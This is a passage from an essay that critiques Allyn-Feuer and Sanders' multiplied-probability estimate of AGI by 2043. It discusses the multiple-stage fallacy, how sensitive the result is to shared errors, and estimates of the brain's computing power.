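The product is 0.4 percent. The two software steps multiply to 24 percent, the three steps about cost, robots and production to 4.4 percent, and the chances of avoiding each of the five possible derailments to 38 percent.

The usual criticism of such calculations is that they commit what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate chance, and almost automatically gets a tiny product. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver put his chance of surviving each at about 50 percent, which made his overall chance roughly 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three such stages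 is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the later ones should be higher than 50 percent. People find it hard to adjust for that in advance. They also tend to overlook ways of reaching the end without passing every stage.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this objection themselves, admitting that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a low result. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that they adjusted each probability for the success of earlier steps. They assume, for example, that chip factories and power stations would be built much faster in a world close to AGI than they are today. Other adjustments lower the total, because they think governments would be more likely to regulate, and rival powers more likely to go to war, once AGI was close.

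Those are reasonable answers, but the result is still very sensitive to small, shared errors, so someone slightly too pessimistic about every step will be far too pessimistic about the total. The ten chances have a geometric mean of 58 percent. If it were 79 percent, the product would be 10 percent, and at 90 percent it would be 35 percent.

Correcting one step changes much less. The lowest figure, 16 percent for cost, depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give an 80 percent chance that AGI needs computing power within four orders of magnitude of that. They put today's hardware five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost, and expect it to gain at most about two. AGI would therefore have to run on about a thousandth or less of the computing power they attribute to the brain. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve,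 the chance of that is 17 percent, close to their 16 percent.

Bostrom suggested to IEEE Spectrum that the cortex performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. If the figure for the brain is a hundred times too high, the chance of passing the cost step rises to about 37 percent, but the final product of the probabilities is still only 0.9 percent.

A low chance of AGI by 2043 also doesn't imply that it will take centuries. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is likely eventually and put "substantially higher" odds on it after 2043. They give a 60 percent chance that somebody will invent the algorithms by 2043, the part of the work that Hanson expected to take two to four centuries.
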